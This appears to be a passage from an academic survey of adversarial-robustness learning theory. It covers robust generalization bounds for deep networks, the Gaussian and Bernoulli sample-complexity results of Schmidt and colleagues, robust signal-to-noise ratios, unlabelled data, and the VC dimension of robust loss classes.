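Without an adversary, the proof builds the list one layer at a time. The training inputs are fixed, so it is enough to approximate W₁x at n known points. After the proof replaces W₁ with a matrix from the list, the inputs to the next layer are again n known points, so the same step can be repeated for each layer. A related method, peeling, removes the last layer and bounds the complexity of the D-layer class by that of the (D − 1)-layer class on the same examples.

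The inputs an attacker chooses depend on the network's weights. Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain that this makes both methods fail, because the worst-case input for the lower layers alone is generally not the worst-case input for the whole network. For example, in the network f(x) = w₂w₁x with w₁ > 0, the input within ε of x that gives the lowest output is x − ε when w₂ = 1 and x + ε when w₂ = −1, even if the first layer is unchanged. The inputs to the first layer therefore can't be fixed before the second layer is chosen.

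Two networks with nearly equal weights can also reach their worst-case losses at very different points, but we can still bound the difference between those losses. Suppose f has a higher worst-case loss than f′ on some example, and reaches it at the point x*. The worst-case loss of f′ is at least its loss at x*, so the two worst-case losses differ by at most the difference between the ordinary losses of f and f′ at x*. Xiao and colleagues call x* an intermediate adversarial example.

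The same argument applies to lowest scores. For example, when x = 1 and ε = 0.1, the linear functions with weights 0.1 and −0.1 have lowest scores of 0.09, at the point 0.9, and −0.11, at the point 1.1. These scores differ by 0.20, less than the difference of 0.22 between the two functions at 1.1.

The lemma requires no formula for the attack, so it works for any network. But x* depends on both f and f′, so the list must be accurate everywhere the adversary might move the training inputs, not just at the inputs themselves.

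### Earlier attempts

Several groups replaced the worst-case loss with something easier to analyse. Khim and Loh used a transformation of the network they call the tree transform. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used an upper bound on the worst-case loss obtained by semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization. With an ℓ1 limit on the first layer's weights, their generalization bound has no explicit dimension factor, as in the linear case. Gao and Wang (2021) used the loss at the point found by the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single gradient step.

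Xiao and colleagues (2026) object that none of these results bounds the robust generalization gap, since each concerns the complexity of a substitute loss. The objection is correct but matters more for some substitutes than for others. The losses of Khim and Loh and of Yin and colleagues are never below the worst-case loss, so their training average plus a complexity term is still an upper bound on robust test error, but it does not bound the gap between robust training and test error. The single-step loss is never above the worst-case loss, so a bound on it limits the loss under that attack but gives no guarantee against a stronger one.

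Xiao, Fan and colleagues kept the true worst-case loss and covered the weights themselves, in work they first released in 2022. If two networks have nearly the same weights, their outputs are close at every input of limited size, including perturbed inputs. Let Mᵢ limit the Frobenius norm of layer i, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let R be the largest ℓ2 norm of a training input and P the number of weights in the network. For an ℓ2 attack, and for a loss and activations that change at a rate of at most 1, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove

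Rad(G(ε)) ≤ 24 (R + ε) M₁⋯M_D √(P ln(3D)) / √n

The factor √P appears because the number of grid points needed to fill a ball in P dimensions grows exponentially with P. This factor makes the bound very weak. If (R + ε)M₁⋯M_D is at least 1, the right-hand side falls below 1 only with more than 576 training examples per weight, and modern networks often have more weights than examples. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to (R + ε)M₁⋯M_D/√n for a suitable activation function and dataset. This shows that the dependence on the weight norms and ε is real, but not that the factor √P is necessary.

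For ℓ∞ attacks, the factor R + ε becomes √d times the sum of ε and the largest coordinate of any input. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, the factor is only 3% larger than without an adversary, though this figure is a little misleading because √d now multiplies the clean part of the bound as well. Limiting the ℓ1 norm of each row of the weight matrices removes the √d from both parts.

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), whose approach Xiao and colleagues (2024) review, cover the perturbations instead. They replace each ball around a training input with a finite grid of points and treat those points as additional fixed inputs. With 21 grid values per coordinate, each example has 21^d grid points. The bound depends on the square root of the logarithm of this number, which is proportional to √d.

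PAC-Bayes bounds measure how much random noise one can add to a network's weights before its outputs change noticeably. Neyshabur and colleagues derived a clean bound for deep networks this way in 2018. Xiao and colleagues (2026) cite two extensions to robust error, by Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) and by Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023). Farnia and colleagues assume that the learner knows the adversary's attack algorithm. Yin and colleagues point out that this is a weaker setting than a worst case over the whole ball. The PAC-Bayes argument is easier to adapt than the layer-by-layer cover because its central estimate limits the effect of weight noise at every input up to a given norm. The estimate therefore also holds for perturbed inputs if the limit on the norm is large enough to include them.

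### One cover for all inputs

Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a cover that works for every input and whose size depends only weakly on the number of weights. For the weight matrix of layer i, let sᵢ be an upper bound on the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and let aᵢ be an upper bound on the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Let m be the largest number of units in any layer, counting the d inputs as a layer, and let R_ε be the largest ℓ2 norm of any point the adversary can reach from a training input. The activations map 0 to 0 and, like the loss, change at a rate of at most 1.

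The proof starts with a single matrix W whose entries sum to at most a in absolute value. Such a matrix is an average of very simple ones, each with at most one non-zero entry, equal to a or −a. Draw t of these simple matrices at random, choosing each position with probability proportional to the size of W's entry there, and average them. The expected squared Frobenius distance between this average and W is at most a²/t, so at least one possible outcome W′ lies within a/√t of W. There are at most (2m² + 1)^t outcomes. To get within distance τ, we need t = a²/τ², rounded up, and the logarithm of the length of the list is about

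(a²/τ²) ln(2m² + 1)

The size of the matrix now appears only inside a logarithm, but the sum of the absolute entries, a, has to be small.

The approximation holds at every input because ‖Wz − W′z‖₂ ≤ τ‖z‖₂ for every vector z. The printed proof has a gap here because W′ can depend on the input in one lemma, but the next lemma requires a single W′ for all inputs. Approximating W itself in Frobenius norm, as above, closes the gap with a list of the same size.

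Now replace the layers of f one at a time with matrices from their lists, using distance τᵢ for layer i. The input to layer i has norm at most R_ε s₁⋯sᵢ₋₁, so the replacement changes the output of that layer by at most τᵢ times this amount. The layers above can stretch the change by at most sᵢ₊₁⋯s_D. (The replacements have to respect the limits sᵢ too. Choosing a nearby matrix that does so at most doubles τᵢ.) Adding the D changes gives, at every perturbed point x′,

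‖f(x′) − f′(x′)‖₂ ≤ R_ε s₁⋯s_D (τ₁/s₁ + ⋯ + τ_D/s_D)

By the argument about intermediate adversarial examples, the worst-case losses of f and f′ can't differ by more than this either.

What remains is to divide a total error τ among the layers so that the combined list is as short as possible. The best choice makes τᵢ proportional to aᵢ^(2/3) sᵢ^(1/3). The logarithm of the list's length is then about

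(R_ε s₁⋯s_D A / τ)² ln(2m² + 1), where A = (Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The square root of this expression is proportional to 1/τ, and Dudley's integral turns it into a bound of order 1/√n. With probability at least 1 − δ, in the form that Xiao and colleagues (2024) state,

robust gap ≤ Õ( R_ε s₁⋯s_D A / √n + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. If there is no adversary, R_ε equals R, and the formula is a clean bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published in 2017. All the other quantities describe the weights and are the same for both errors.

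### Which clean bound it matches

The first version of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound measures each layer by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, like the robust bound above. The later version uses the (2,1)-norm, which is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the rows. This can be smaller by a factor of up to the square root of the width. For example, for a 512 × 512 matrix with entries of size 1/√512, the (2,1)-norm is 512 and the sum of absolute entries is about 11,600.

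This improvement would be hard to carry over with a cover that works at all inputs. A row with ℓ2 norm at most 1 can point in any direction in d dimensions, so a list that comes close to every such row has a length exponential in d. The clean proof avoids this problem because its cover only has to be accurate at n known points.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) give another clean bound, proportional to R√D M₁⋯M_D/√n, which depends on the Frobenius norms and the depth but not on the width. The robust bound of Xiao, Fan and colleagues also uses Frobenius norms but has an additional factor of √P. So whether the clean and robust bounds have the same form depends on how one measures the weights. They match for spectral norms combined with sums of absolute entries. For the other two measures, the clean bounds are better than the robust bounds described here.

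The theorem by Xiao, Sun and colleagues supports the claim that the best upper bounds of one type are nearly identical for standard and robust generalization when the weight limits are the same. Their conclusion that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical" is broader than the theorem supports.

### The factor of √d

Yin and colleagues proved that under ℓ∞ attacks the adversarial Rademacher complexity of networks has a lower bound that depends explicitly on dimension. They contrasted this with clean bounds that depend only on weight and data norms. Xiao and colleagues (2024) write that their bound reduces the dependence on dimension from at least √d to logarithmic. Both results are correct, because the remaining factor of √d is inside R_ε. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every coordinate by ε has ℓ2 norm ε√d, so R_ε can be as large as R + ε√d.

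The agreement is visible in a network whose activation function leaves its input unchanged. If one unit in each layer carries all the signal, the network is a linear classifier whose weight vector can have an ℓ2 norm as large as s₁⋯s_D. By the linear theorem, the complexity of its worst-case margins is at least about 0.35 ε√d s₁⋯s_D/√n. The upper bound also contains ε√d s₁⋯s_D/√n, multiplied by A and logarithms. Xiao and colleagues (2024) also include a two-sided linear bound in which the dimension is explicit.

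For the small colour images of norm 28 in the previous section, R_ε is at most 29.74, so the robust bound requires 13% more examples to reach the same level. This is the same increase as in the linear upper bound with the extra term as first published.

The upper bound can also contain a √d that the true complexity does not. When D = 1, the network is a linear classifier with weights w, and s₁A = a₁ = ‖w‖₁. The part of the bound due to the adversary is then ε√d‖w‖₁/√n, up to logarithms. The direct calculation for linear classifiers gave at most ε‖w‖₁/(2√n), which is 111 times smaller when d = 3,072. The √d appears because the network proof measures the perturbation in ℓ2 norm, while weights with a limited ℓ1 norm are sensitive only to the perturbation's largest coordinate. The bound therefore does not show the advantage that ℓ1 limits give the classifier under ℓ∞ attacks.

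### The comparison for Lipschitz functions

For the class of all L-Lipschitz functions, the comparison is between the complexities themselves instead of upper bounds on them. The adversary at most doubles the complexity because, as the opening section described, the worst-case squared loss is the larger of two clean losses. More and colleagues use the identity max(u, v) = (u + v + |u − v|)/2 to show that the complexity of a maximum is at most the sum of the two separate complexities, which gives the factor of two.

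A network with spectral norms sᵢ and activations like the ReLU is Lipschitz with L = s₁⋯s_D, so it belongs to such a class. But the class is enormous, and its complexity falls very slowly as n grows. For d ≥ 3 and inputs in a region of diameter 1, More and colleagues bound the robust complexity by a constant (which depends on d) times

(1 + L) n^(−1/d) + √(r/n)

Here r limits the average squared worst-case loss. Localization restricts the class to functions with a small r, to measure only the functions a good learner might choose. It does very little to tighten this bound. With d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the term it can shrink, √(r/n), is already at most 0.018, while the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.996. Halving that factor would take 2^3072 times as many examples. The perturbation radius does not appear in the formula.

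More and colleagues nevertheless report that the radius matters at the local scale. They consider functions that overfit, with a clean training loss below the noise level by some amount η, and derive a minimum value for L. To do so, they combine the upper bound above with the opening section's lower bound on the robust gap, which introduces the radius and weakens as Lε grows. For a fixed ε and a very large n, the minimum L levels off at a constant divided by ε.

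The same inequality with ε = 0 also applies to these functions, because the overfitting condition involves only clean loss, which never exceeds the worst-case loss. It gives a stronger result: the minimum L keeps growing in proportion to n^(1/d), whatever the adversary's radius. The dependence on ε therefore comes from using the weaker of the two inequalities, and is not evidence that robust complexity changes with the radius.

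### What networks do in practice

The 49-point robust gap on CIFAR-10 that Yin and colleagues quote comes from a residual network that Madry and colleagues trained in 2018. According to Xiao and colleagues (2026), later methods by Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) reached a robust accuracy of about 80% in training and 60% in testing, which is a gap of about 20 points. Of the roughly 29-point reduction, 13 points came from lower robust test error and 16 from a worse fit to the training data.

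Xiao and colleagues (2026) also measured both kinds of gap, in image classifiers from the VGG family that they trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. The paper appeared in June 2026 but was first submitted in April 2023, so some of the experiments may be several years old. The table puts the CIFAR-10 results for VGG-19, a 19-layer network, beside the earlier figures, which are also for CIFAR-10.

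| Network and training | Error | Training | Test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, ordinary training | clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| VGG-19, ordinary training | robust | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| VGG-19, adversarial training | clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| VGG-19, adversarial training | robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |
| Residual network, adversarial training (2018) | robust | 4% | 53% | 49 |
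| Later methods (2020–21) | robust | about 20% | about 40% | about 20 |

The robust gap is 0 after ordinary training only because the attack succeeds on every training and test image. A VGG-19 trained this way is, under attack, close to a real example of the opening section's class of models, which has worst-case loss 1 everywhere and no adversarial complexity.

The adversarially trained VGG-19 allows a more direct comparison, because both of its gaps come from the same weights. The robust gap is 2.24 times the clean gap. In *Bridging the Gap*, the clean and robust bounds contain the same factor from the weights, and the robust bound is R_ε/R times the clean one, or about 1.06 times for images of norm 28. If the actual gaps were proportional to these bounds, they would be almost equal.

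Margins could explain part of the difference. The ramp loss with threshold γ changes at a rate of 1/γ, so a network with larger margins has a smaller bound. An attack lowers the margins, so γ should be smaller in the robust bound than in the clean bound for the same network. A clean threshold about 2.1 times the threshold under attack would raise the ratio from 1.06 to the measured 2.24. But this agreement would only weakly support the theory, because the bounds that Xiao, Fan and colleagues compute for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed 10⁹, and bounds that large are compatible with any gap.

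Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain the 26 and 59 points differently. They compare the factors that do not depend on the weights, which are R√D/√n in the clean bound of Golowich and colleagues and (R + ε)h√(D ln D)/√n in their own robust bound, where h is the largest width. They take the higher robust factor as a sign that the adversary itself widens the gap. But most of the difference between the factors comes from h, which does not depend on ε. Since h counts the input layer, it is at least 3,072 here, and the ratio of the two factors is above 3,000. The ratio would stay that high even as ε approached 0 and the robust gap approached the clean gap. The comparison correctly points to a wider robust gap, but mainly because the clean bound comes from a sharper method of proof.

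Robust overfitting is even harder to explain by the input norm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied this effect, which More and colleagues summarize as follows: further adversarial training can keep lowering the robust training loss while robust test performance gets worse. The architecture, images, n, ε and R_ε all stay fixed during a run, so a norm-based bound can account for the widening gap only through changes in the weights and margins.

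Xiao, Fan and colleagues measured the weights of 88 trained models. For each model, they multiplied the Frobenius norms of all the layers and divided the product by the margin, taken as the 5th percentile over the training images. They divided by the margin because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every score without changing any prediction. The normalized product was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, for VGG networks of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers and on both datasets. So even if the clean and robust formulas are the same, their values differ between ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

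Two features of this measure make the size of the difference hard to interpret. The margins of the adversarially trained models are margins under attack, so the ratio would rise somewhat even if the weights stayed the same. The product also magnifies small changes. Increasing the norm of every layer in a 19-layer network by 20% would make the product 32 times as large. By comparison, the clean gap of VGG-19 was only 2.5 times as large with adversarial training as with ordinary training. The measured change is in the direction the theory predicts, but the two training methods differ in much more than the weight norms they produce.

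A better test is to change the norms directly, which weight decay does by penalizing the squared weights. Xiao, Fan and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the norms and narrowed the gaps, but the networks also fit their training data less well. At a coefficient of 0.01, 20 times their usual setting, training failed completely, and the adversarially trained models still had the larger norms. They suggest that a network with small weights may be unable to fit the perturbed training images, so adversarial training pushes it towards large weights, and it then generalizes badly. They present this as a hypothesis that would take much larger experiments to confirm.

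## How many examples each kind of accuracy needs

Showing that robust accuracy takes more data requires a proof that covers every learning method, which the bounds for linear classifiers and deep networks don't provide. Such proofs mostly concern artificial distributions, for which one can work out everything that can be learned from a training set. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on data and robustness in *It Is All About Data* and found that most formal derivations rely on such simple distributions.

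### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, introduced the best-known example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is an unknown vector with ‖θ‖₂ = √d, so its coordinates typically have size about 1, and g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise. The two classes form round clouds around θ and −θ. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), and at that level any single coordinate is mostly noise in high dimensions.

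A natural classifier averages the training examples after flipping the negative ones, w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. This average equals θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate. When d is large, ⟨w, θ⟩ is close to d and ‖w‖₂ is close to √(d(1 + σ²/n)). The margin of a new example is Gaussian with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so

clean error ≈ Φ̄( (√d/σ) · 1/√(1 + σ²/n) )

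where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. With n = 1 and a large σ, the argument of Φ̄ is about √d/σ². If σ = c·d^(1/4), this equals 1/c² in every dimension, and the error is below 1% for c = 0.65 or less. One example is then enough.

An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. If the coordinates of θ are spread like standard Gaussian draws, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d‖w‖₂, which gives

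robust error ≈ Φ̄( (√d/σ) · (1/√(1 + σ²/n) − 0.8ε) )

In the clean formula, the large factor √d/σ compensates for a poor estimate of θ. In the robust formula, the same factor multiplies a difference that stays negative until n is on the order of ε²σ², or ε²√d when σ² is proportional to √d. The table evaluates both formulas for σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 0.5.

| Dimension d | σ | Clean error, one example | Robust error, one example | Examples for 1% robust error |
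|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.004% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 160,000 | 10 | 0.003% | over 99.9% | 27 |
| 2,560,000 | 20 | 0.003% | over 99.9% | 90 |

From one row to the next, √d grows by a factor of 4. The last column grows by slightly less, and its growth factor approaches 4 as d increases.

Schmidt and colleagues prove a version with explicit constants. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is at most 1/4, then 64ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1% with high probability. If ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough for robust accuracy as well.

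### Why no other method escapes

Averaging is only one method, and a cleverer one might need fewer examples. To rule this out, Schmidt and colleagues draw the coordinates of θ from a standard Gaussian distribution and calculate what the training set reveals about them. Let z̄ be the average of the yᵢxᵢ. Given the training set, the best estimate of θ is

m = n/(σ² + n) · z̄

and, as far as any learner can know, a new positive input comes from a Gaussian cloud centred at m and a new negative input from an identical cloud centred at −m. Suppose no coordinate of m is larger than ε in absolute value. The adversary may then subtract m from every positive input and add m to every negative one. Both clouds end up centred at 0, the input carries no information about its label, and every classifier is wrong half the time.

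What remains is to check how large m is. Over random training sets, each coordinate of m has variance n/(σ² + n), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 log d) standard deviations. The attack therefore works until n is roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). With a safer constant, the theorem gives an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d)

When σ² is proportional to √d, the right-hand side is of order ε²√d/log d. Clean accuracy is not affected in the same way because the distance between the centres, 2‖m‖₂, combines contributions from all d coordinates. The attack has to cancel m coordinate by coordinate, which is possible when each contribution is small.

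The learner in this proof may use any model and unlimited computing power. The adversary needs the training set but not the classifier, and it applies the same shift to every input in a class, so the same attack works against every learning method. The proof also covers the case where no adversary perturbs individual inputs but the class means change by up to ε per coordinate between training and use.

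The theorem averages over θ drawn from a Gaussian prior, so it applies only to learners that start with no other information about θ. A method that already favours the right kind of θ could succeed with fewer examples. For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into network architectures could help.

They call their two bounds nearly tight, which is true of the dependence on d and ε but not of the constants. At σ = d^(1/4)/32, the number of examples proved sufficient is more than 500,000 · log d times the number proved insufficient. In the last row of the table, the unsimplified lower bound shows that no method gets below about 49% robust error with three examples, while averaging needs 90. In the first row, it rules out nothing, even for a single example. The theorem shows how the number of examples needed grows, but it gives no usable figure for images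 with a few thousand coordinates.

The complexity bounds for linear classifiers do not reflect this difference, because the clean bound is so loose. Inputs in the Gaussian model have norm about σ√d, and the best classifier of norm 1 has typical margin √d. The clean bound therefore requires on the order of σ² examples, which here is √d, although one is enough. The paper makes the same point about standard margin bounds. Under attack, the typical margin is still at least (1 − ε)√d, and the adversary's extra term is small compared with the input norm, so at ε = 1/4 the robust bound requires less than twice as many examples as the clean bound when d is large.

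### Binary inputs, where the classifier matters

The second distribution that Schmidt and colleagues study is the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of x and θ is −1 or +1. Each xⱼ equals yθⱼ with probability 1/2 + τ, independently for each j. If τ is a large enough constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a clean error of 1%.

Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. Their average margin is at most 2τ‖w‖₁, and the attack reduces it by ε‖w‖₁, so they can withstand attacks only up to a radius of order τ. For ε below 3τ, any method that outputs a linear classifier needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples to do appreciably better than guessing. When ε is of order d^(−1/4), this bound is of order √d/log d, as in the Gaussian model. For ε above 3τ, every linear classifier has robust error of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data.

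If a classifier first rounds every coordinate to −1 or +1, one example is enough for both clean and robust accuracy at any ε below 1. Rounding restores the original input exactly, so the robust error equals the clean error. For example, when τ = 1/8, each coordinate agrees with its class 62.5% of the time. With that τ and d = 10,000, no linear classifier is reliable at ε = 0.4, but rounding still works at ε = 0.99.

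Rounding cannot help in the Gaussian model, where the lower bound also covers nonlinear classifiers. Bernoulli inputs are isolated points, and a perturbed input stays closer to its original point than to any other. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, a perturbed positive input can look exactly like an ordinary negative one. Two distributions can therefore have the same clean sample complexity but very different robust sample complexities.

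Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on images by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and the modified network needed far fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours are not close to binary.

They also trained networks on subsets of increasing size from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset, they kept the best result over several training radii and model sizes. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took more images than reaching the same clean accuracy, and on SVHN clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Unlike the Gaussian theorem, these results don't rule out a better method, because they cover only adversarial training with the networks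 tested.

### The robust signal-to-noise ratio

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, remove most of the restrictions on the Gaussian model. The class means are ±μ for any vector μ, the noise can have any unknown covariance matrix Σ, and the adversary's perturbations can come from any closed, convex set symmetric about 0. They keep d fixed and let n grow.

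Write ‖v‖_Σ for √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which measures a vector in units of the noise. The clean signal-to-noise ratio is s = 2‖μ‖_Σ, the distance between the class means in these units, and the best possible clean error is Φ̄(s/2). For the robust version, let z be the allowed perturbation that brings μ closest to 0, and define

r = 2‖μ − z‖_Σ

The best possible robust error is Φ̄(r/2), a result Dan and colleagues restate from Bhagoji and colleagues. With independent unit noise and an ℓ∞ attack, subtracting z moves each coordinate of μ towards 0 by ε, stopping at 0. Features whose class mean is within ε of 0 therefore do not help a robust classifier, even if they are useful on clean inputs.

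An example from the paper shows how much s and r can differ. Let d = 10,000 and ε = 0.06, with unit noise. In the first problem, every coordinate of μ is 0.06. In the second, one coordinate is 6 and the rest are 0. Both problems have s = 12 and a best clean error of about one in a billion. The first has r = 0, and no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. The second has r = 11.88, and its best robust error is still about one in a billion.

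The same substitution of r for s carries over to learning. The excess error is the amount by which a learned classifier's error exceeds the best possible. Dan and colleagues construct an estimator whose excess robust error is at most of order

r · e^(−r²/8) · d/n

and show that no estimator can improve on this by more than lower-order factors in r. The lower bound follows from a comparison between problems. For every clean problem with signal-to-noise ratio r there is a robust problem with the same ratio in which every classifier has at least as much excess error, because the adversary can always shift the class means to recreate the clean problem. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean rate, with s in place of r.

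Both errors therefore shrink in proportion to d/n, and the difference lies in the exponential factor. For unit noise and an ℓ2 attack of radius ε below ‖μ‖₂, r = 2(‖μ‖₂ − ε), and the robust rate is about

exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2)

times the clean rate, leaving out powers of r and s. (The printed formula for the logarithm of this ratio has the wrong sign, but the paper's conclusions use the right one.) For ‖μ‖₂ = 3, the same excess error takes about 4 times as many examples at ε = 0.5 and about 12 times as many at ε = 1. The ratio stays bounded if ε is at most of order 1/‖μ‖₂. It can grow polynomially in d once ε‖μ‖₂ reaches the order of log d, and exponentially when ε‖μ‖₂ is of order d.

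Those ratios compare absolute excess errors, and most of the exponential slowdown they show comes from the attack raising the best achievable error rather than from slower learning. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, the best achievable error is 0.13% without an attack, 0.62% at ε = 0.5 and 2.3% at ε = 1. It is proportional to e^(−r²/8), up to a power of r. If the target is an excess error of, say, a tenth of the best achievable error, the exponential factor cancels, and clean and robust accuracy both need on the order of d examples, up to powers of r and s.

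The rates of Dan and colleagues are consistent with the one-example result of Schmidt and colleagues. Dan and colleagues' estimator has to estimate the covariance matrix, which takes more than d examples, and its rates apply to large n. The one-example result applies to training sets far smaller than d, in a model with very widely separated classes.

The estimator computes the sample mean and covariance, finds the corresponding z, and builds the weights from μ − z. The simple averaging classifier does not subtract z and converges to the best clean classifier, which in general is not the best robust one. Let d = 50, with unit noise and ε = 0.1, and let μ have 1.1 in its first coordinate and 0.1 in all others. The best robust classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a robust error of 15.9%. The averaging classifier uses all 50, and its robust error levels off at 19.9% as the data grow.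 Dan and colleagues observed the same plateau in simulations with this kind of mean vector.

### When more data makes robust training costlier

A larger training set can also change how much adversarial training reduces clean performance. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, train two linear classifiers on the same examples, one normally and one adversarially, and compare their test losses on unaltered inputs. They call the difference the cross generalization gap. It differs from both the robust generalization gap and the boundary error because it compares two clean losses.

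The inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates and class means ±μ, where every μⱼ is at least 0. The loss is −y⟨w, x⟩, the weights satisfy |wⱼ| ≤ W, and the attack is ℓ∞. With this loss, training sets each weight separately. Let uⱼ be the training average of y times the j-th coordinate. Ordinary training sets the weight to W or −W, according to the sign of uⱼ. Adversarial training does the same when |uⱼ| is above ε and otherwise sets the weight to 0.

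Suppose first that μⱼ is larger than ε. With few examples, uⱼ is so noisy that the ordinary weight often has the wrong sign, and a classifier loses little by setting it to 0. With more examples, uⱼ is usually positive but still often below ε, so adversarial training drops a weight that would have helped, and the gap widens. With enough examples, uⱼ settles above ε and the gap closes. For one coordinate with μ = W = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9, the gap is 0.03 with one example, peaks at 0.39 near 25 examples, and falls to 0.31 at 100 and 0.06 at 1,000.

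If μⱼ is smaller than ε, uⱼ settles below ε and adversarial training permanently sets the coordinate's weight to 0. The gap then keeps growing with n, towards Wμⱼ for each such coordinate. The paper gives a limit twice as large, which would require adversarial training to put full weight in the wrong direction, even though a weight of 0 has a lower worst-case loss. The factor of two does not affect when the gap grows or shrinks. Chen and colleagues find similar trends, with oscillations, in the Bernoulli model.

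The theorem shows that more data can widen a difference in loss, which need not be a difference in the share of mistakes. For example, halving all the weights of a linear classifier halves its average margin and so increases the loss, but changes none of its predictions.

### Labels and examples

In the Gaussian model, the inputs form two clouds centred at θ and −θ, so a learner can estimate the line through these points without labels. It needs a label only to decide which end is positive. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, find the unit vector v that maximizes Σᵢ ⟨v, xᵢ⟩² over the unlabelled inputs, then use one labelled example to choose between v and −v. For σ of order d^(1/4), ε up to 1/2 and d large enough, this method needs on the order of d unlabelled inputs and a single label to achieve a robust error of at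 most 1% with high probability.

This uses more inputs in total than the √d labelled examples that averaging needs. Another method removes that difference by training a classifier on the few labelled examples, using it to label the other inputs, and averaging all of them as if those labels were correct. Since one example gives a clean error of 1%, nearly all the assigned labels are right. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states that on the order of √d unlabelled inputs are enough for an estimator of this kind when σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. Zhai and colleagues report that two other groups, Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues, independently reached similar results for self-training in 2019 and improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with additional unlabelled images.

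The total number of inputs can't fall much further. A learner could ignore labels, so the lower bound of order ε²√d/log d applies to labelled and unlabelled inputs combined. Unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed, so it helps most where inputs are cheap to collect but expensive to label.

For general distributions, Zhai and colleagues bound the robust error by the clean error plus the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the prediction. This second term does not depend on the true label, so a learner can use unlabelled inputs to reduce it. But their theorem uses the term's exact value over the whole distribution, which a learner can only estimate from a finite sample. If the learner chose the model because its predictions were stable on that sample, the estimate has its own generalization gap.

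### VC dimension and the robust loss class

Results for one distribution don't establish how many examples are enough for every distribution. In PAC learning, a learner has to come close to the best classifier in a given class, whatever the distribution. Without an adversary, the necessary and sufficient numbers of examples both grow linearly with the VC dimension of the class, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023).

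A sample of order d suffices for linear classifiers even under attack, which answers a question Schmidt and colleagues had raised. Cullina and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of these classifiers stays at d + 1 under any norm-bounded attack. The Gaussian model is consistent with this, since one example and √d examples are both fewer than d. The guarantee is only that the learned classifier will do nearly as well as the best linear classifier, which may itself have high robust error, as in the Bernoulli model.

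Other classes behave differently. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) studies the class of worst-case 0-1 losses, called the robust loss class. If this class has a finite VC dimension, minimizing the robust training error is enough to learn robustly, with a sample size proportional to that dimension. But that dimension can be arbitrarily larger than the VC dimension of the original class.

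To see why, take k points far enough apart that the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. For each subset of these points, define a classifier that outputs −1 at one point inside the ball of each member of the subset and +1 everywhere else. The −1 points are chosen so that no two classifiers share one. With k = 3, there are 8 classifiers and 12 such points in total.

No pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of labels, so the class has VC dimension 1. Two private points of the same classifier always receive equal labels. Two private points of different classifiers never both receive −1, and an input that is not a private point always receives +1. But the robust loss class has VC dimension at least k. When all k points have true label +1, their clean losses are all 0, but a classifier's robust loss is 1 exactly on its chosen subset, and every subset occurs.

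A proper learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may output any function. The difference rarely matters for clean PAC learning, where choosing the member with the lowest training error is enough. Under attack, however, some classes can be learned only by an improper learner.

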